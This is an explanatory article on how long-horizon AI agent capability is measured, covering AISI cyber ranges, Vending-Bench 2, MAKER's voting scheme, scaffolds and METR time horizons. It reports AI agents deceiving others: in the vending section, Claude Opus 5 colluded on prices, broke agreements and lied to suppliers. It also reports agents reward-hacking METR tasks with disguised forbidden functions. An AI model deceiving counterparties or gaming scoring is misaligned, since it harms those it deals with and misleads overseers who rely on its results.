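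AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, scores a model by the average number of steps it completes over ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens. AISI plots this average against the tokens used, because agents usually get further when they can use more. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI judged that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A model's score on the range therefore depends on the token limit, and a higher limit may raise it.

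In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. By May, a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 17.

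An average of this kind is a poor measure of how often a model finishes. Ten runs that all stop at step 17 average 17, and so do five complete runs and five that stop after two steps. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished the range, so at least one of its runs went far beyond the average.

A stall is also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI notes that it's impossible to tell from the curve whether such a model lacks the technical skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Sinha and colleagues could rule out the first explanation because they supplied all the knowledge the task required, but no realistic exercise can do that.

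By December 2026 the strongest models were solving a harder range than this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the harder range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median solution took 15.4 hours of running time and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't show what the public can do with them.

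The headline results for Zero Energy count solved runs instead of steps. When a task has no planted route, agents can solve it in different ways, and a fixed list of stages doesn't fit all of them. More realistic tasks in other fields have the same problem.

### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench has no fixed list of steps either. In one run of the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report its $2 daily fee to the FBI. Its developer, Andon Labs, has since built a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent that runs a simulated business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating by email. The agent has to deal with suppliers who may cheat it, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the account balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

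According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, in which the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens. It can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time, around a thousandth of what it writes, and the software trims the rest. The agent has to keep notes to remember in autumn what a supplier charged in spring. The test therefore mainly measures consistency over a long period, and few of the individual decisions are difficult.

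When an agent runs a vending machine, its mistakes cost money but seldom end the run. Andon Labs describes a model that paid $2.40 per can of soda and $6 per energy drink, which left little room for profit. An agent can make up for a bad order with later profits, whereas a single wrong move invalidates a Towers of Hanoi solution.

The latest results come from a version in which agents compete. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 a year in the ordinary version, more than five times as much, although competition probably reduces what anyone can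 earn.

The reported failures also differed in kind from those of 2025. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 agreed on prices with its rivals while secretly charging less, broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Keeping up a deception over many emails takes the consistency that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacked. That consistency raises the final balance whether or not the conduct is acceptable, so a higher score doesn't mean that an agent can more safely run a business unsupervised.

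### Comparing steps across domains

These tests count very different things as a step, and they also treat mistakes differently.

| Test | One step | Effect of one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | One lookup and one addition | Ends the error-free run |
| Towers of Hanoi | One move of a disk | Spoils the solution |
| HORIZON | One necessary action | Depends on whether the agent repairs it |
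| The Last Ones | One stage, often many commands | Uses up tokens, but the agent can try again |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One message | Usually costs some money |

Step counts can rank models within a single test if the scaffold and token budget are the same. Kimi K3 got further through The Last Ones than GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. The difference in steps isn't proportional to the difference in capability, because the later stages need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed.

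Step counts can give a misleading comparison of difficulty even between two tests from the same field. Another AISI range, "Cooling Tower", has only seven steps, but the version of Claude Mythos Preview that finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts finished this one in 3 of 10.

Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that researchers might tentatively compare 60% success on web tasks of 15 necessary actions with 60% success on robot tasks of eight. The comparison shows which agent gets through more actions before it becomes unreliable, which is useful to somebody deciding how often to check its work. But it can't show which agent does the harder or more valuable job, because steps vary in size. A step in The Last Ones takes an expert about 37 minutes on average, by AISI's estimate, while looking up a number and adding it to a total takes a few seconds.

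## How checking and voting lengthen a chain

The Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has practically no chance of finishing it alone, but *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved it without a mistake using a model of roughly that accuracy. MAKER queries the model several times for each move and accepts only an answer that wins a vote.

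### One move per call

MAKER makes separate calls to the model for each move. Each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a short procedure that solves the puzzle. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position.

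Models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a call can produce a different reply. MAKER repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the twenty-disk run k was three, so a move was decided immediately if the first three replies matched. MAKER then passes the winning position to the call for the next move and drops everything else. This keeps the model's earlier mistakes out of its input, which removes self-conditioning. Zhao's fresh starts required a halfway value already known to be correct, whereas voting supplies a starting value that is very probably correct.

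MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model overlooked that a disk lay underneath another, listed three legal moves when there was only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the output limit.

The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model with no special training in reasoning. Larger reasoning models made about as few errors on single moves but would have cost thousands of dollars more over the whole run.

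### What a lead of three votes buys

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped series ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It contains k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. That factor gives the odds that the right answer wins, and the chance of getting all s steps right is

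1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^s

If each vote is 99% accurate, the odds that the winning answer is correct are 99 to 1 with a lead of one vote, about 970,000 to 1 with a lead of three and 96 million to 1 with a lead of four. Over 1,048,575 moves, a lead of three results in an average of 1.08 wrong decisions and a 34% chance of making none. A lead of four raises that chance to 98.9%.

| Lead required | 50 steps at 95% per vote | 1,048,575 steps at 99% | 1,048,575 steps at 99.9% |
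|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 87% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The last column is closest to the actual run. Meyerson and colleagues wanted at least a 95% chance of success. At about one error per thousand steps, that requires a lead of at least three votes.

The total number of replies grows only slightly faster than the length of the chain. At 99% accuracy, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of choosing the correct answer by 99, so a chain a hundred times as long needs a lead of five instead of four. With a lead of k votes and accuracy p, each step takes about k/(2p − 1) replies on average. That is 4.1 for a lead of four, and a lead of five takes a quarter more. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of replies grows as s × ln s.

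This depends on voting after every step. If each reply covered 1,000 moves, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would get a whole reply right about once in 23,000 attempts, and two replies would count as votes for the same answer only if every move matched. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that voting on 100 moves at a time would roughly double the cost, and voting on 1,000 at a time would multiply it by about 17,000.

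### Errors that all the samples share

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Meyerson and colleagues tested it by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding long and malformed replies had only a small effect on average accuracy, but it removed many of these double errors, which mattered more.

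Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies, the model mistook the first disk in a peg's list for the top one, which is listed last, and so moved disk 13. Some of these replies put disk 13 at the front of the new list and others put it at the end. MAKER counts only exact matches, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. The right answer won, and later samples increased its lead.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which the same voting rule fails much sooner. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11 (143 moves) but only 16% with n = 12 (168 moves). The model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually by leaving a checker out of a long row of identical ones.

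Voting lowers accuracy on moves where the model makes the same mistake more often than it answers correctly. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead.

Isolating each move can also make a hard move less accurate. On one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé's system, LEAD, therefore looks ahead when samples disagree. It has the model predict eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before, and then takes a vote among these predictions on the disputed move. That raised o4-mini's success at n = 12 from 16% to 56%, but also raised the tokens used per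 puzzle from 1.3 million to 5.6 million. Because LEAD looks ahead only when the first samples disagree, a mistake they all share can still get through.

Different models found different moves hard, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models, though that won't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

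When attempts share errors, extra votes cannot bring the error rate below a certain level. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the example of a bookkeeping entry that goes wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. Even unlimited votes leave an error rate of about 0.7%. For fifty such entries, voting would raise the chance of getting them all right from 6% to about 70% at most. Correlations can be much higher. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports values from 0.53 to 0.97 for repeated samples from one model.

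### When no two good answers match

MAKER also relies on people to do the planning. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure and the division into steps because they wanted to test execution alone. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they had agents split the problem themselves and vote on the split. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Unlike most work, though, multiplication has one right answer. Two programmers can repair the same login page correctly without writing any of the same lines, so counting matching replies would be of little use.

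A scaffold can instead have a model judge the candidates. Before every action, METR's Triframe has several copies of the model propose an action and other copies rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated one. The benefit seems to depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with a plain loop, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse.

Most scaffolds for long open-ended jobs check larger pieces of work. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a design program for about 25 hours, using 13 million tokens and writing 30,000 lines of code. Choi kept the specification, the plan, the working instructions and a progress log in separate files that the agent could reread. After each stage, the agent had to run tests and fix any failures before continuing. The program worked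 but wasn't ready for real users. The experiment had no second run without the files or the tests, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

An engineering post by Anthropic describes a small comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 working alone and the same model in a three-part scaffold, both given a one-sentence request for a tool that makes video games. The model alone produced a program whose games ignored the player's input, while the scaffold produced one with playable games at more than 20 times the cost. In the scaffold, one agent expanded the request into a specification, another wrote the program, and a third clicked through it like a user and sent back a list of faults. At first the checking agent found real faults but approved the work anyway, and its judgements became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

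Such parts of a scaffold can become unnecessary as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as its context window filled up, and summarising the record didn't fix this. Anthropic's earlier scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh one, which received written notes on the state of the work. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so Anthropic removed this step. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the job into stages and moved the check to the end.

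### Keeping an audited record

*LongHorizon-Harness*, from a research group at Alibaba, reports larger comparisons. Its manager keeps a record of requirements, files and established facts, but has no access to the computer. An executor carries out one subtask, and the scaffold then deletes the executor's working history. An auditor inspects the computer without changing anything or seeing that history. The manager marks a requirement complete only when the auditor's evidence supports it.

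All the results in the table use the model Qwen 3.7-Plus.

| Benchmark | Ordinary scaffold | LongHorizon-Harness | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop and command line) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as much output |

The first two comparisons are more informative because Claude Code ran the agent's loop on both sides. On OSWorld, the ordinary agent could only operate the screen, while LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line, which may explain some of the gain. With Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the OSWorld tasks, the number fully completed rose from seven to twelve. LongHorizon-Harness completed eight tasks that the ordinary agent had not, but did not complete three that the ordinary agent had.

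On one WeaveBench task, the ordinary agent kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box in a network-analysis program for more than 400 steps. In the audited run, the manager recorded the failure and what evidence was still missing, so later executors went straight to collecting that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 in the ordinary run to 0.92 in the audited one.

The effect varied with the task. On Terminal-Bench, success rose by 17 percentage points on tasks rated easy, 4 on medium tasks and 12 on hard ones. Success on mathematics tasks fell from 92% to 75%. The easy tasks and the mathematics tasks had only 12 runs each, so those two changes are the least certain. An auditor can send back a wrong answer but can't give the model a skill it lacks. It can also confirm a wrong answer if it misinterprets the task.

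The experiments never remove the manager, the auditor or the fresh contexts one at a time, so they can't show which part produces the gain. On WeaveBench, some of the gain may come from using more than twice as many tokens. The Terminal-Bench result is better evidence for the design, since success rose while token use fell.

### How much of a horizon belongs to the scaffold

A time horizon, or a maximum number of steps, depends on the scaffold and budget as well as the model. MAKER is the extreme case. If gpt-4.1-mini made one error in a thousand moves, it would have a 50% chance of completing 693 moves on its own. If each move were instead decided by voting until one answer led by three votes, and errors were fully independent, it would have the same chance of completing about 690 million.

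The effect is far smaller on ordinary tasks. If all the tasks in a benchmark are equally long, Ord's half-life model can roughly convert success rates into time horizons. Going from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench would then triple the 50% time horizon, and the Terminal-Bench gain would lengthen it by about 40%.

An unsuitable scaffold can lower a model's score as much as a good one raises it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software repairs in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for such work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. Changing the scaffold can also change which model scores higher. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a Claude model beat a GPT model on Terminal-Bench in one scaffold and lost to it in three others by up to 30 points.

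Some of these differences may be due to chance, since many comparisons rely on a single run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares differences between scaffolds with differences between repeated runs of the same scaffold. Across seven models, no scaffold was consistently ahead on the paper's hard tasks. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a higher score either. In one case the paper cites, a model scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, even though the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

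The same question arises for METR's time horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the recent progress in practice came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses it by testing models only in its own scaffold. But METR had already tested both products, and *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither gave a clearly longer horizon than METR's simpler scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results at random, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a plain loop 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe 14.5% of the time.

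That comparison has its own limits. Developers built Claude Code and Codex mainly to work alongside a person, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there. METR's adaptations of the two products were also imperfect.

Raising the token budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its horizon in METR's test, but doubling the number of allowed steps made a large difference on the web tasks in *Odysseys*. A larger budget helps only if the agent would otherwise run out before finishing. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR also changed the infrastructure that runs its tests, though most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error.

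## How human working time became the measure of task length

Each step-counting test covers only one kind of task. METR wanted a single scale for very different tasks and for models released years apart, from GPT-2, which in 2019 could only continue a piece of text, to agents that work on a research problem for hours.

Ordinary benchmarks don't provide such a scale. The tasks in a benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so early models fail nearly all of them and later models pass nearly all. Researchers then move on to a harder benchmark, with only a rough idea of how much harder it is. METR researcher David Rein describes this problem in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*.

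In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed rating general AI systems by how long human experts would need to match them. A "one-month" system would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month for the task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a measurement, using software and research tasks. The first version appeared in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and the team later added newer models.

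### Why time and not steps

The time a skilled person needs for a task is the same whichever agent attempts it, while the number of steps can vary. Human time also distinguishes between tasks with the same number of steps. METR's shortest tasks all have a single step, but some take a person one second and others 30. Rein thinks the number of actions would also be a reasonable measure and expects it to rise with human time, but considers it harder to estimate.

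Ord calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. Other researchers have adopted the unit. *BRIDGE* (2026) presents a way to predict human times from models' results, so that each new benchmark doesn't need its own timing study.

But time is a poor measure of how much a person has to know. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who can do them, though the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. By 2025, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, but they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight, a weakness that a scale based on expertise would miss.

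METR's tasks don't completely separate the need for expertise from the need for a long series of actions. In one long task, the agent must find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. Rein says this depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates over all their models, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes.

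### The tasks

METR combines three sets of tasks. The last column shows their numbers in Time Horizon 1.1, the update of January 2026.

| Set | Content | Human time | March 2025 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | Single decisions, sums and missing words of code | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | Programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
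| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | Open-ended machine learning research | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |

One of the short tasks takes a person three seconds. The task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run) from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. A medium task takes a person 56 minutes. The agent gets examples of data files before and after a conversion, and has to work out the rules and write a Python script that applies them. A long task takes a person eight hours. The agent has to write custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program for testing trades, aiming to make the program 30 times faster without changing what it does.

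METR created the very short tasks because HCAST's shortest tasks take people about a minute, and the earliest models couldn't complete anything that long. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench. GPT-2 couldn't process enough text to work in the scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero. METR wrote 71 short tasks before testing any model on them, to avoid favouring one, and then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

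A program can score every task, and agents can do all of the HCAST tasks by typing commands. A single mistake has severe consequences in very few tasks, partly because METR wanted to limit the cost of timing people. An agent can usually recover from an error, which it cannot do in the chains described by the formula pⁿ.

### Timing people

METR pays contractors to attempt the longer tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They work in the same environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours, including the attempts on short tasks.

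The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. One slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average, so the geometric mean suits times that often differ by a factor of two or more. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make task lengths about 25% longer.

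Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons. The pay scheme also gave them an incentive to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. METR therefore considers many failures poor evidence of how hard a task is. The contractors' own 50% time horizon, calculated in the same way as a model's, would be about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

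But leaving out failed attempts also introduces a bias. If only the faster people finish a hard task, it will seem shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues expect this to affect the longest tasks most, since often fewer than half of the attempts on them succeed.

RE-Bench instead gave people a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task counts as eight hours long. An agent succeeds at a task if it reaches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it.

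METR's own staff did the very short tasks in a web app that timed only how long they took to read and answer each question. The usual set-up would have added seconds or tens of seconds, far too much for a two-second task. This overhead matters less for longer tasks, but researchers who watched 50 recordings found that, in tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people still spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

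METR had no successful timed attempt for 21 of the original HCAST tasks, so it estimated their lengths from informal test runs and similar tasks.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as an unexpected output format. It then runs the agent on the full suite, with six independent runs per task, compared with eight in the original study. In each run, the agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time.

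Some tasks have a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. METR counts a run as a pass only if the agent's score reaches the target that the human contractors had to meet. An agent that gets most of the way to the target receives no credit for that run.

METR also checks the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring to pass without doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Automatic scoring alone would miss some cases. For example, one RE-Bench task forbids certain functions from PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, but models sometimes use them indirectly in ways the scoring program can't detect.

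The reviewers also check whether the agent had enough tokens to show what it could do. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks down, tasks need fixing and people have to review the results.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

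1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. Going from one minute to two minutes therefore has the same effect on the odds of success as going from four hours to eight.

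The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and on this curve they equal (h/t)^β. Each doubling of the task's length divides them by 2^β. To find the horizon at any other success rate p, METR rearranges the formula:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first published figures for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These give a β of about 0.815. Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the natural logarithm of the odds of success by 0.815 × ln 2, or 0.565, which divides the odds by about 1.76.

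An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. The odds are even for a 137-minute task, and each halving of the task's length multiplies them by 1.76. Reaching four to one therefore takes ln 4 / ln 1.76, or about 2.45, halvings. Dividing 137 by 2^2.45 gives about 25 minutes.

The same curve gives these predictions for other lengths:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 84% |
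| 34 minutes | 76% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% |

The success rate falls more gradually here than in Ord's half-life model, in which a 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

The 80% horizon comes from the same h and β as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. METR notes that the 80% horizon can fall when an agent gets better at very long tasks, because this flattens the curve. METR publishes no 99% horizon because its task suite is too small to support one.

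To fit the curve, METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most probable. METR gives similar tasks less weight so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate the fit. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 crossword tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each agent separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of older ones.

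The fit originally included a penalty that made the curves slightly too flat. METR (2026) reports that correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR calculates the margin of error by resampling. It randomly picks task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage. It then refits the curve. The original study did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors, says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

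Much of this uncertainty is shared between models. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about how fast horizons have grown than about the horizon of any particular model.

### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

By January 2026, the original suite had too few tasks that the best models could still fail. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR kept the method but enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, all from HCAST, and removing 15. It also revised the task definition, the human time or both for 53 tasks. METR removed or revised tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to reward-hack.

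The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks, and the lengths of the others are estimates. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

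Some horizons changed considerably between the two suites, even for the same model. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Changes like these made growth since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. Horizons from the first suite therefore aren't directly comparable with those from version 1.1.

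METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source system from the AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference in scores, and both did better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them. On the enlarged suite, the three models it compared had almost the same horizons in both systems. METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the new tasks and to chance.

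The enlarged suite soon became too easy as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

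### What a time horizon does not measure

METR has published a list of common misreadings of the time horizon, the most basic of which is to confuse it with the agent's running time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish agents' running times, because these depend heavily on the scaffold and on the company that runs the model.

"50%" is also easy to misread. It could mean that an agent can do half of all two-hour tasks or that it has an even chance on each one, and METR says the truth is somewhere in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

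METR's tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do all intellectual work that takes people two hours. An agent's horizon can be far shorter in other areas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's original suite, but METR estimates the model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

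The contractors had little or no background knowledge of their tasks, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an employee who knows the job does in a day. In a small experiment with real repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

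At those ratios, a task at GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes would take a maintainer 8 to 27 minutes. The gap is probably smaller for METR's benchmark tasks, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a program can't score.

Doubling the time horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over to an agent. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but METR expects its failures to be more complicated and to take more human work to fix. To calculate how much time an agent saves, researchers would also have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking its output.

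Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret. Most projects of that length involve working with others, but nobody answers questions or gives feedback in METR's tasks. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual guidance, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR says its tasks don't determine which interpretation is right.

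## How often an agent must succeed to be called reliable

METR's first curve for GPT-5 predicts that the model will succeed about two times in three on a task that takes a person one hour. Whether that counts as reliable depends on what happens when it fails.

### Why the headline figure is 50%

METR focuses on the 50% horizon because it is easier to estimate reliably, as Ord notes. Success changes fastest with task length around the middle of METR's curve, so a small error in the success rate barely changes the horizon there. On GPT-5's curve, going from 50% to 49% lengthens the horizon from 137 minutes to 144, while going from 99% to 98% more than doubles it, from 29 seconds to 69.

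A single run also helps most to locate the curve when the agent has a 50% chance of success. The information it gives is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%. One run on a task that the agent completes half the time therefore gives about as much information as 25 runs on tasks that it completes 99% of the time.

Even the 50% horizon becomes imprecise when the suite has few tasks hard enough for an agent to fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

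### When half is enough

A 50% success rate is useful if checking is quick and a failed attempt does no harm. Suppose a task takes a person time t, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes time c. If the person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, using the agent saves pt − c on average. For a one-hour task with a ten-minute check, a 50% agent saves an average of 20 minutes. If the check takes 40 minutes, the same agent wastes an average of ten minutes, and it would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to save any.

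Harmful failures change the calculation much more. If each failure also causes damage that takes time d to repair, the average saving is

pt − c − (1 − p)d

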